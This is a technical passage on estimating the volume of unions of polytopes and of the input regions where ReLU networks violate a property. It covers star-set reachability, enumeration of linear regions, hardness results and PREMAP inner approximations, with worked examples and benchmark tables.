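The program ttc uses a thinned sample to estimate the volume of the solution set of a formula in linear real arithmetic, which combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". It first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and lists combinations of values that make the formula true. Each combination defines a polytope, and these polytopes may overlap because a combination can leave some variables unassigned. ttc then estimates the volume of each polytope by Gaussian cooling and processes the polytopes one at a time. Because the original streaming method counts the elements of finite sets, ttc rounds the sampled points to a fine grid.

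Earlier programs split the solutions into disjoint polytopes, which can take many more pieces than allowing them to overlap. For example, splitting the union of the two overlapping squares into disjoint rectangles takes at least three. In the most extreme case that Shaw and colleagues report, 7 overlapping polytopes replaced 20,595 disjoint ones.

Shaw and colleagues compared ttc with SharpSMT, the best earlier tool, on 1,131 instances with a limit of one hour each. ttc solved 1,112 of them, while SharpSMT solved 145 with estimated volumes and 142 with exact ones. The instances suit ttc well, because Shaw and colleagues built them as unions of 6 to 42 overlapping cubes, zonotopes and simplices in 6 to 34 dimensions. They left out the standard benchmark formulas, where the older tools wrongly return a volume of zero for very thin polytopes. None of the test instances comes from a neural network,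 although neural networks are one of their motivations.

They could check accuracy only on the 142 instances with exact volumes. The median error was 5.9% and the largest was 39%, well below the requested limit of 80%. When they requested a limit of 10%, the largest error exceeded it. This alone does not contradict ttc's guarantee, which allows some failures. But the guarantee also assumes random points whose density is close to uniform everywhere, and hit-and-run is not guaranteed to produce such points, even with long walks.

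### The sunflower family

The usual guarantee for a random walk bounds the total variation distance between its distribution and the uniform one. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues proved that this guarantee is not enough for unions if the bound stays fixed as the number of bodies grows.

Their counterexample is a family of bodies arranged like a sunflower. The core is a regular (m − 1)-dimensional simplex, which has m facets. Each body consists of the core and one petal, a flat pyramid on one of the facets. The petals do not overlap, and the ratio of each petal's volume to the core's is a.

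Take a = 0.01 and m = 23, so the dimension is 22. Suppose the sampler for each body returns uniform points from the core and none from the petal. Its total variation distance from uniform is the petal's share of the body, 0.01/1.01, or slightly less than 1%. Suppose also that the volume estimate for each body is the volume of the core, which is too low by the same fraction.

An algorithm would receive exactly the same data from the sunflower as from 23 identical copies of the core with perfect samplers and exact volumes. The union of the copies has the volume of the core, while the sunflower's union has 1.23 times that volume. No single estimate is within 10% of both, so any algorithm that relies on these samples and volumes must fail at least half the time on one of the two families. With a thousand bodies and the same a, the sunflower's union has 11 times the volume of the core.

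Membership tests do not help if the algorithm applies them only to sampled points, as the estimators above do. Every sampled point lies in the core and therefore in all m bodies, so the Karp–Luby estimator would record 1/m each time and return the volume of the core.

Real random walks do not avoid the petals completely. Banerjee and colleagues ran ttc on 20 sunflowers with the same walk length as in their test on thin boxes. The error tended to grow with the number of petals and again exceeded the target on some instances. They still consider the worst case much too pessimistic for hit-and-run.

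### Alpona

Banerjee and colleagues replace total variation distance with a condition they call (η, β)-closeness. The sampler's density must be within a factor of 1 ± η of the uniform density, except in a region that contains at most a fraction β of the body's volume and at most a fraction 2β of the sampled points.

The algorithm, Alpona, uses η = ε/32 and β = ε/(32m). Each exceptional region therefore has at most ε/(32m) of the volume of the union, and all m of them together have at most ε/32. For the 23-body sunflower with ε = 0.1, β is about 0.014%, so a sampler that misses a whole petal, which has almost 1% of the body's volume, fails the condition.

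Alpona keeps a thinned sample, as ttc does, but works with continuous points and needs no grid. It proceeds as follows.

1. For each new body, delete the stored points that lie in it.
2. Estimate the body's volume to within a factor of 1 ± ε/32.
3. Draw the number of new points from a Poisson distribution whose mean is p times the estimated volume.
4. While the old and new points together exceed (576/ε²) · ln(16m/δ), keep each with probability 1/2 and halve p.
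5. Generate the new points with an (η, β)-close sampler and add them.

The result is again the number of stored points divided by p, which Banerjee and colleagues prove is an (ε, δ)-approximation. For the 23 bodies, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 606,000 stored points. Each volume needs to be accurate only to within 0.3%, regardless of the number of bodies. This requirement is much looser than Bringmann and Friedrich's ε²/(47m).

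Alpona makes m volume estimates and draws at most about (m/ε²) log(m/δ) random points, which matches the lower bound of m/ε² up to a logarithm. If each body contains a ball of radius r and lies in one of radius R, their hit-and-run bound for one point is of order

n²(R/r)² · (n log(R/d₀) + log(m/ε)),

where d₀ is the starting point's distance from the boundary. The number of bodies appears only inside a logarithm, so a thousand times as many bodies adds only about 7 to the term in brackets. In theory, slightly longer walks therefore remove the sunflower problem.

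The older bound of Lovász and Vempala multiplies the accuracy term by n³ instead of n². If R/r is bounded and we ignore constants, the improvement from n³ to n² starts to affect the total running time when log m exceeds about (log n)⁴, and it saves the full factor of about n only when log m exceeds about n(log n)⁴. In ten dimensions, the union would need more than a trillion bodies for any effect and more than 10¹²² for the full saving.

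The constants are a more serious problem. The older bound, which has an explicit constant of 10¹¹, gives nearly 10¹⁹ steps per point for a regular simplex in 22 dimensions when the walk starts at the centre. A program that runs Alpona with much shorter walks would lose the guarantee, just as ttc does. Banerjee and colleagues report experiments with ttc but none with Alpona.

### When pieces of a violating set overlap

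The exact linear regions of a network do not overlap, so the total violating volume is the sum of the volumes of their violating parts. Disjoint pieces are also easier for samplers, as Banerjee and colleagues show. If no point lies in more than τ bodies, Alpona can use β = ε/(32τ), and τ is 1 for disjoint pieces. Small regions that the samplers miss then cannot add up to a large share of the union, however many pieces there are.

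Pieces that only approximate the violating set may overlap, for example if a program grows a polytope around each violation it finds. If every piece contains only violations, adding their volumes can overstate the violating volume, so the sum is not a guaranteed minimum. If the two squares were such pieces, the sum would be 800, although they cover only 700. Dividing the sum by τ gives a guaranteed minimum, here 400. If the pieces instead cover all the violations and possibly some safe inputs, their sum is a valid maximum even when they overlap, but it may be much too high.

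The Karp–Luby estimator can also correct for the safe inputs in such a cover. For each sampled point, the program runs the network and records 1/k(x) if the output violates the property and 0 if it does not. The average of these values times S is an estimate of the violating volume. The relative variance is at most S divided by that volume, so few samples are enough even for very rare violations if the pieces fit the violating region closely and overlap little.

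## Adding up region volumes in ReLU networks

A program has to find a network's violating regions before it can add up their volumes, because the weights do not list them. One way is to pass the whole input box through the network layer by layer and cut it wherever a neuron switches on or off.

### Star sets

A star set describes a polytope through coefficients. It has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α = (α₁, …, αₘ). It contains the points

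x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

for all coefficients that satisfy the inequalities.

*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2019) uses star sets to compute every output a ReLU network can produce from a given input region. An affine layer x → Wx + b changes the centre c to Wc + b and each basis vector vᵢ to Wvᵢ, and leaves the inequalities the same.

The ReLU takes more work. For each neuron j, the program does the following.

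1. Find the smallest and largest values of the coordinate xⱼ on the star, by solving two linear programs.
2. If xⱼ is never negative, leave the star unchanged.
3. If xⱼ is never positive, set the j-th coordinate of the centre and of every basis vector to zero.
4. If xⱼ can have either sign, split the star in two. One part gets the extra condition xⱼ ≥ 0. The other gets xⱼ ≤ 0, and its j-th coordinate becomes zero as in step 3.

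Each condition on xⱼ is a linear inequality on α, because xⱼ is an affine function of α. A network with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ stars, and each star gains at most one inequality per neuron.

The layers change the centre and the basis, but not the meaning of α. If the first star has centre zero and the coordinate axes as its basis, α is the network's input, so even an inequality from a neuron in the last layer is an inequality on the input.

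When a star reaches the output, the program adds the inequality for a violation. If some coefficients satisfy the whole list, they form a polytope of violating inputs. Tran and colleagues prove that these polytopes together contain every violating input. Triangulation or Lawrence's formula then gives the volume of each one. (If the first star has a different basis, the volume in α has to be multiplied by the absolute value of that basis's determinant.)

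### The two-input example as stars

The example from the first section has hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and output y = h₁ + h₂. A violation occurs when y exceeds 1/2. The first star has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between 0 and 1.

The first affine layer maps the centre to (0, −1) and the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the star's points are now (α₁ − α₂, α₁ + α₂ − 1). Both coordinates range from −1 to 1, so each neuron can be active or inactive, and the star splits twice.

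| New inequalities | Centre | Basis vectors | y | Condition for a violation | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ ≥ α₂, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1 | (0, −1) | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | 2α₁ − 1 | α₁ > 3/4 | 3/16 |
| α₁ ≥ α₂, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | α₁ − α₂ | α₁ − α₂ > 1/2 | 1/16 |
| α₁ ≤ α₂, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1 | (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | α₁ + α₂ − 1 | α₁ + α₂ > 3/2 | 1/16 |
| α₁ ≤ α₂, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | none | 0 |

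The areas again add up to 5/16.

The areas must be measured over the coefficients, because sizes in the output space don't give the fraction of inputs that violate the property. In the output space, each of the first three stars is the whole interval from 0 to 1, so they overlap completely, and the fourth is a single point although it holds a quarter of the inputs. Half of the output interval lies above 1/2, but only 31.25% of the inputs violate the property.

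### Avoiding empty patterns

A program that tried all 2ᴺ activation patterns would spend almost all its time on empty ones. The star method avoids many of them by splitting only on undecided neurons, but the published algorithm computes the pre-activation ranges only once per layer, so it can still create empty stars. Suppose the example had a third neuron with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ − 1/2. This pre-activation can have either sign over the whole square, but it is always negative on the two pieces with x₁ ≤ x₂, so splitting those pieces on it would create two empty stars. A linear program can detect that a star is empty.

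These linear programs take up much of the running time. The tool paper *NNV* (2020) describes a version that first estimates each neuron's range from the ranges of the individual coefficients. For example, if α₁ and α₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the pre-activation α₁ + α₂ + 1 lies between 1 and 3, so no linear program is needed.

Other programs start from the region containing one input and move to its neighbours. As Woods and colleagues explain, a neighbouring region's pattern differs in a single neuron. In the example, the triangle where both neurons are active borders the top triangle, where h₁ is off, and the bottom triangle, where h₂ is off. But a neuron whose inequality is redundant has no facet on the region, and switching it gives a pattern that no input produces. The program must therefore find the redundant inequalities, typically by solving one linear program per inequality.

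Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, list input-space regions one at a time in this way. Their program can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region, which speeds up a yes-or-no check. A volume computation cannot stop early, because it needs all the unsafe regions.

The fastest enumerator of 2026, presented in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), combines the two approaches. It first moves across facets from one region of the first layer to the next. Within each of those regions, it does the same with the neurons of the second layer, and so on. Each region of a layer lies inside exactly one region of the layer before, so many processors can work on different parent regions without checking each other's results.

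After crossing a facet, Hyperlyve solves a small linear program to find the largest ball inside the new region. If the ball's radius is almost zero, the region is empty or a sliver, and Hyperlyve drops it. When several neurons change state at the same hyperplane, Hyperlyve flips them together, since flipping only one would give a pattern whose region is empty.

Yarbrough and colleagues report that RPM gives wrong results when many hyperplanes meet at one point. In a volume computation, any region that is missed leaves its volume out of the total. A simple way to check for this is to add up the volumes of all the regions, including the safe parts, since the sum must equal the volume of the input box.

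*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) avoids empty patterns by using a program called SpaceScanner, which runs the network on concrete inputs and records the constraints each one satisfies. It skips inputs whose pattern it has already recorded. Every recorded pattern contains at least one input, but small regions may take a long time to find.

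### Following only the boundary

Visiting every region may not be necessary. A barrier certificate is a function that is zero on a surface separating the states a control system can reach from the unsafe ones. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) checks certificates that are ReLU networks. Its method uses interval bounds to find one region that the zero surface touches, then moves only to neighbouring regions that the surface also touches.

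They do not compute volumes, but the boundary of a violating set determines its volume. Lasserre's facet formula also holds for non-convex sets with flat sides if each distance from the origin has the right sign.

In the example, the violating set has six sides. The right, top and bottom sides of the square contribute 1, 1/2 and 0. The three inner edges, on the lines x₁ = 3/4, x₁ − x₂ = 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ = 3/2, contribute −3/8, −1/8 and −3/8. Half of the total is 5/16.

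Following the boundary of the violating set would avoid listing regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, except along the sides of the input box. But a violating set can have several separate parts. Following one boundary finds only one of them, and the total omits any part that the program never reaches.

### How many regions there are

In a single layer, each neuron switches on one hyperplane. N hyperplanes in n dimensions create at most

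C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane cuts in two every region it passes through. The number of these regions is the number of pieces into which the earlier hyperplanes divide the new one, which is the same counting problem in one dimension less.

Two neurons and two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, as in the example. A layer of fifty neurons over five inputs allows up to 2,369,936 regions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ activation patterns.

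Further layers can cut each region again. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so repeating the argument for each layer gives an upper limit of 2,369,936⁶, or about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. Hyperlyve found 39,835 regions in the ACAS Xu network and input region that Yarbrough and colleagues tested. Worst-case formulas therefore give little idea of how many regions a trained network has, and the only way to know is to count them. Exact counting is #P-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

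### The cost of measuring each region

The total work is roughly the number of regions times the work per region. In an arrangement of hyperplanes in n dimensions, the average region has at most 2n facets, which is ten for a network with five inputs. A five-dimensional polytope with ten facets has at most 42 vertices, and computing its volume with Lawrence's formula takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations. If the ACAS Xu regions are similar, computing all 39,835 volumes takes about 400 million operations, or less than a second on an ordinary processor.

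Even if every region had 93,942 vertices, the maximum for 310 inequalities, computing the volumes would take about 15 minutes. For networks with so few inputs, the main problem is finding the regions.

The computation takes much longer as the number of inputs grows. A 20-dimensional region shaped like a slanted cube has only 40 facets but more than a million vertices. Computing its volume with Lawrence's formula would take about 17 seconds at a billion operations per second, and a million such regions would take more than six months.

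Randomized programs are still slow when a network has many regions. PolyVest took 73 seconds to estimate the volume of one 40-dimensional cube, and at that rate a million regions would take 2.3 years.

A program can save some of this work by measuring only the regions that contain violations. It can also use a fast approximate check to discard large parts of the input box as safe before splitting them into regions.

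### Enumeration experiments from 2019 to 2026

Tran and colleagues tested their exact method on ACAS Xu networks in 2019, using 90 processor cores. For one network and property, the computation took 31 seconds, compared with 790 on one core. They then tightened the property so that the network violated it. Of the 421 output stars, 60 reached the unsafe outputs, and the program assembled the complete violating set from them in 0.99 seconds. They plotted this set and suggested using it for retraining, but did not compute its volume.

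Running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), the same method finished on all 45 networks in about two hours for property 3 and 20 minutes for property 4. For properties 1 and 2, it exceeded a five-hour limit on 31 of the 45. Properties 1 and 2 allow the other aircraft to be in any direction, while property 3 restricts the direction to a range of 0.12 radians, so its input box crosses far fewer regions. The face-lattice method, a different technique that is also exact, can also return the complete violating set.

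Image networks were much harder for Tran and colleagues' exact method. On handwritten-digit networks with 784 inputs, it finished within an hour for one with 140 neurons but not for one with 250.

Later programs were much faster at yes-or-no checks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that nnenum verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop.

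The table shows Yarbrough and colleagues' 2026 results for listing every region on a 64-core processor. Relucent is another enumeration program from the same year. A dash means the program did not finish within an hour.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | – | – | 78 s |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97 s | 72 s | 5 s |
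| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4 s | 37 s | 5 s |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | – | – | 940 s |

The last two networks both have eight inputs and two hidden layers. Rejoin has four times as many neurons and almost 8,700 times as many regions, though the two also differ in their training and input regions.

In May 2026, Woods and colleagues wrote that listing every region is generally infeasible even for small networks. These results suggest that this is too pessimistic for networks with few inputs, but they do not contradict it for networks with many, since none of the five has more than eight inputs.

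Yarbrough and colleagues built Hyperlyve to prove that control systems are stable, so it does not compute volumes either. But it uses Qhull to find the facets and vertices of every region, which the exact volume methods need. Computing an exact violation rate for an ACAS Xu network should therefore take little longer than the eight seconds it takes to enumerate the regions.

The star-set work led to a program called NNV. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) extend star sets to video, graphs and uncertain weights. They note that exact analysis can become intractable for large networks, because the work can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, so they add a sampling-based mode with probabilistic guarantees for these networks. NNV3 can still compute exact star sets, but the paper reports no violating volumes.

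### Programs that measure as well as list

SpaceScanner turns its list of patterns into guaranteed bounds on a probability. The bounds hold no matter when the program stops, and they tighten as it finds more patterns. Suppose it has found only the right and bottom triangles in the two-input example. Together they contain a violating area of 1/4 and a safe area of 1/4. The other half of the square is unexplored, so the violation rate lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

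This approach was slow by later standards. On an ACAS Xu robustness test from the SpaceScanner paper, Boetius and colleagues report average times of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner and 18 seconds for their own method, which divides the input space into boxes.

*Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) estimates the probability of each of six random activation patterns in an ACAS Xu network. Its sampler, SYMPAIS, starts from one input with the right pattern and concentrates on the surrounding region. This works well because the region is convex and so has no separate parts for the sampler to miss. With the same number of samples, SYMPAIS gave better estimates than direct random sampling. However, it does not find the patterns, and adding up thousands of regions would require a separate run for each.

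*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) computes a network's range as a union of polytopes, then computes the volumes of those polytopes. Its fairness measures compare the network's ranges for different values of a sensitive input, such as gender. As the two-input example shows, the volume of a set of outputs can differ greatly from the share of inputs that produce those outputs, so these measures are not violation rates.

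In 2023, Tran and others introduced ProbStars, which are star sets whose coefficients have a Gaussian distribution. The probability of a violation is then the sum of the Gaussian probabilities of the unsafe stars, just as the violation rate is the sum of their volumes under a uniform distribution.

In 2026, Li and colleagues reran the ProbStar program on nine ACAS Xu networks with property 2. The program dropped every branch with a probability below 10⁻⁵ to limit the number of stars. The runs took 2.5 to 12.5 minutes in parallel. The upper and lower bounds on the probability of safety differed by 4.6 to 12 percentage points.

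For the network with the widest gap, the probability of a violation is between 0.03% and 12%. If dropped branches account for the whole gap, the program dropped more than 12,000 of them, each with negligible probability, and their combined probability was far larger than that of the violations it found.

The problem was worse for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The program dropped branches below 10⁻³, and the gap was 36 to 83 percentage points. Li and colleagues' own method, which uses boxes, gave a narrower gap in less time on every network in both tests, but it ran on a graphics card, which ProbStar could not use.

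The uniform violation rates of 0.15% to 2.2% for ACAS Xu in the first section also come from dividing the input box into smaller boxes. None of the enumeration experiments above produced a comparable set of exact rates from linear regions, although computing the geometry is now feasible.

### Why the randomized guarantee does not carry over

Each violating piece is a convex body, so its volume has an FPRAS. Given a list of the pieces, their total volume has one too. But the list is not part of the input, and finding even one violating piece can be very hard, so this does not give an FPRAS for the violating volume of a network.

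A network with one hidden layer can encode the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. Take positive integers a₁, …, aₙ and a target t, and let the inputs range over the unit cube. Define

y = 1 − |a·x − t| − Σᵢ aᵢ · min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ),

with a violation when y > 0. ReLUs can compute both non-linear terms, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and, for inputs between 0 and 1, min(x, 1 − x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). The network needs 2n + 2 hidden neurons.

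If some of the numbers add up to t, set xᵢ = 1 for those numbers and xᵢ = 0 for the others. Both penalties are then zero and y = 1. Because y is continuous, it stays positive on a small neighbourhood inside the cube, so the violating volume is positive.

Conversely, suppose that y > 0 at some input x. Rounding each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1 changes a·x by at most Σᵢ aᵢ · min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). After rounding, a·x is therefore less than 1 away from t. It is also an integer, so it equals t, and the numbers aᵢ whose xᵢ was rounded to 1 add up to t.

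With the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and target 3, the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give y = 1. With the numbers 2 and 4 and the same target, y is never positive.

An estimate with a relative error below 100% must be zero when the volume is zero and positive when the volume is positive. A fast (ε, δ)-approximation would therefore show, with high probability, whether a solution exists. An algorithm could use the approximation repeatedly to decide whether to include each number in turn, and then check that the chosen numbers add up to t.

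This algorithm would never report a false solution, and it would usually find a true one if any existed. Problems with a fast randomized algorithm of this kind form the class RP. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. The number-choosing problem is among the hardest in NP, so a fast algorithm of this kind for it would imply NP = RP, which hardly anyone believes. So unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the violating volume of every ReLU network within a fixed relative error.

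Random sampling does not contradict this, because it controls only the additive error. For 30 numbers of about 1,000 each, the violating piece around a solution that uses 15 of them fills about 5 × 10⁻¹²⁴ of the cube, so sampling would almost certainly miss it.

Because a single polytope is convex, a linear program can find the ball from which the volume algorithm starts, or show that there is none. In the network above, however, the hyperplanes xᵢ = 1/2 alone divide the cube into 2ⁿ regions, and no known method can quickly identify which of them contains a violation.

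According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026), listing all the regions of a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and n neurons takes n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, up to a polynomial factor. If d and ℓ are fixed, listing the regions and computing the exact violating volume both take polynomial time.

They prove that enumeration is essentially optimal even for deciding whether the output is positive anywhere, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logical problems take exponential time. With one hidden layer, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

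## Approximating the preimage from inside with polytopes

Listing every linear region takes too long when a network has many inputs or many neurons. A program can instead look for larger polytopes that span many linear regions, as long as it can prove that every point in them violates the property. These polytopes usually miss some of the violations, but their total volume is a lower bound on the violating volume.

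The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into that set. The violating set is the preimage of the outputs that break the rule, and the safe set is the preimage of all other outputs. An inner approximation of a preimage is a set that lies within the preimage. Disjoint polytopes inside the violating set give a lower bound on the violation rate, and disjoint polytopes inside the safe set give an upper bound.

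*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) describes a method for building such polytopes. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends and names the method.

### One polytope from one linear bound

We write the output condition as g(x) ≥ 0. In the two-input example, where a violation means y > 1/2, g is y − 1/2. PREMAP finds a linear function that never exceeds g on the input region.

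1. For each neuron, compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u for its pre-activation s.
2. If l ≥ 0, the neuron passes s on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and its output lies between two lines: αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.
3. Work backwards from g to the input. Replace each unstable neuron by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if it is negative. The result is a bound g(x) ≥ a·x + b that holds throughout the region.
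4. Keep the inputs in the region with a·x + b ≥ 0.

All the inputs kept in the last step satisfy g(x) ≥ 0, so they form a polytope inside the preimage. If the output must satisfy several conditions, each adds one inequality to the polytope.

In the example, the pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 both range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. With α = 1 for both, the lower lines add up to y ≥ 2x₁ − 1. This bound is at least 1/2 when x₁ ≥ 3/4, so the polytope is a strip with area 1/4. The violation rate is therefore at least 25%, and the true rate is 31.25%. The strip covers parts of three linear regions, although the program did not list any of them.

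The safe set is defined by 1/2 − y ≥ 0, so we need the upper lines. They give y ≤ x₁ + 1/2, which proves safety only on the edge x₁ = 0. That edge has no area, so the upper bound on the violation rate is still 100%.

### Tuning the slopes

The strip's area depends heavily on the slopes. With α = 1/2 for both neurons, the strip shrinks to the edge x₁ = 1 and has no area. With α = 3/4 its area is 1/6, and α = 1 gives the largest possible area, 1/4. A real network can have hundreds of slopes to choose, and PREMAP adjusts them by following the gradient of the polytope's volume.

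Computing the exact volume at every step would be too slow, so the program estimates it as the share of N random points that fall in the polytope. This share has no useful gradient either. A tiny change of slope usually moves no sampled point across the boundary, so the share stays constant and occasionally jumps. PREMAP therefore replaces the count by a smooth function,

(1/N) Σⱼ σ(minᵢ gᵢ(xⱼ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

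where the gᵢ are the linear lower bounds for the separate output conditions. The minimum has kinks, so the program also replaces it by −log Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ).

At a sampled point with x₁ = 0.7, the linear bound on g is −0.3 for α = 1/2 and −0.1 for α = 1. The point lies outside the polytope in both cases, so the count does not change, but σ rises from 0.43 to 0.48. The average of the smooth function over the whole square rises until α reaches 1, which is also the best slope for the true area.

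Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so an unlucky sample can make the polytope smaller, but it cannot cause a polytope of violations to include a safe input.

### Splitting where the gap is largest

One linear bound is usually too loose for a whole input region. PREMAP divides the region into pieces and computes a separate polytope for each. At every round it estimates how much of the preimage each piece still misses,

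(volume of the piece / N) · (sampled points in the preimage − sampled points in the polytope),

and splits the piece with the largest value. The user can stop at any time, because the polytopes found so far are already a valid inner approximation.

A split can halve the range of one input variable or separate the points where a chosen neuron is active from those where it is inactive. Splitting the example on h₁ cuts the square along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and makes h₁ exact on both sides.

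| Piece | Lower bound on y | Area of the polytope | True violating area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₁ − 1 | 7/32 | 8/32 | 1/32 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 2/32 | 2/32 | 0 |

The guaranteed minimum rises from 25% to 28.1% (9/32). PREMAP would next split the first piece on h₂, which would make the total exact. Splitting on the inputs is less effective here. Halving the range of both inputs divides the square into four equal boxes, but the best polytopes in them still have a total area of 1/4.

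The same cut along the diagonal also improves the approximation of the safe set. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the upper bound is y ≤ (3x₁ − x₂)/2, which proves an area of 1/12 safe. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, it is y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which proves another 1/4 safe. After one split, the violation rate therefore lies between 28.1% and 66.7%.

PREMAP chooses which input to halve by trying all of them and comparing the smooth volumes of the resulting polytopes. Smooth volumes matter early on, when every polytope may still be empty and so have a plain volume of zero. On three control networks, using smooth volumes instead of plain ones reduced the number of polytopes in the inner approximations by 44% on average and the running time by 51%.

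For a network with 784 inputs, trying a split on every input takes too much memory and time, so PREMAP splits on neurons instead. It chooses the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly. With few inputs, halving an input's range is usually better because it can settle many neurons at once. In one small test on a cart-balancing controller, input splitting needed 3 polytopes, compared with 106 for neuron splitting.

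After a split on a neuron, the linear bound needs to hold on only one side of the cut. On the side where s ≤ 0, the program can add βs to the bound for any β ≥ 0, because this term is never positive there. With a single hidden layer, the term can only weaken the bound. In a deeper network, it changes the coefficients of earlier neurons before the program relaxes those neurons, so the relaxation errors can partly cancel. PREMAP tunes β together with the slopes.

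A first-layer neuron switches between inactive and active at a hyperplane, but a neuron in a later layer switches along a bent surface, which cannot be a side of a polytope. A safe choice is to restrict the active side to inputs where a linear lower bound on s is positive, and the inactive side to inputs where a linear upper bound is negative. This leaves a strip between the two sides uncovered. In *PREMAP*, Zhang and colleagues instead allow any plane between the two bounds to separate the sides. The polytopes are then disjoint, but some active inputs can end up on the inactive side, where the bound need not hold.

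### What is proved and what is estimated

As long as each polytope stays on its own side of every cut, the polytopes are certain to lie inside the preimage, because the proof uses no sampled quantities. In PREMAP's experiments, however, coverage is the volume of the polytopes divided by the volume of the preimage, and both volumes are estimated from random points.

In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues close this gap when a user asks whether at least a share p of the inputs meets a condition. The program refines the polytopes until the estimated volume reaches p, then computes the exact volume of each polytope with Qhull. It answers yes only if the exact total also reaches p. Otherwise it keeps refining.

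For a parking network with two inputs, two polytopes gave an exact share of 95.2%, above the required 95%. For VCAS, a system that advises pilots on vertical collision avoidance, six polytopes gave 90.8% in 5.6 seconds, above the required 90%. If the program has split every unstable neuron, the polytopes together equal the preimage, so a total below p proves that the network does not meet the required share.

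The algorithm in the 2024 version omits the exact check and returns yes as soon as the estimate reaches p, although its correctness proof still assumes exact volumes. Two of its three reported results are 90.0% for a threshold of 90%. With 10,000 independent points, an estimate near 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Stopping the first time an estimate crosses the threshold also favours estimates that are too high. The two yes answers are therefore probable, but the published algorithm does not prove them.

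Without exact volumes, the polytopes are a poor way to measure a violation rate. Counting the random points that fall inside them estimates only a lower bound on the rate, while running the network on the same points estimates the rate itself. The polytopes still describe where violations occur and prove that the inputs inside them violate the property.

Exact volumes are practical for more cases than these experiments cover. If the property is a single inequality and the program splits only on inputs, every polytope is a box cut by one half-space. The formula for a cut cube has 2ⁿ terms for n inputs, so a controller with four inputs needs only 16 terms and one with eight needs 256. For more inputs, Ando and Kijima's deterministic scheme approximates the same volume to any chosen relative error.

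Sampling also limits the search for rare violations. When no sampled point is a violation, the estimated gap is zero, and nothing guides the program towards the violations. Polytopes inside the safe set are more useful then, because if their exact volume is 99.9% of the region's volume, the violation rate is at most 0.1%.

### Controllers and images

The table lists *PREMAP*'s results for inner approximations, using the largest region tested for each controller. The Lunarlander controller lands a simulated spacecraft, and the Dubinsrejoin controller steers an aircraft back into formation. Each preimage is the set of inputs that lead to a given action or, for the handwritten-digit images, to the correct digit. The target coverage was 90% for the first two networks and 75% for the others.

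| Network | Inputs that vary | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Time | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | 2 | 20 | 4 | 1.1 s | 94.5% |
| VCAS (average) | 3 | 21 | 15 | 11 s | 90.8% |
| Cartpole | 4 | 128 | 66 | 31 s | 75.5% |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 128 | 97 | 76 s | 75.1% |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 512 | 677 | 590 s | 75.0% |
| Digits, every pixel ± 0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 366 s | 75.1% |
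| Digits, 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 16 | 600 | 678 | 514 s | 42.7% |

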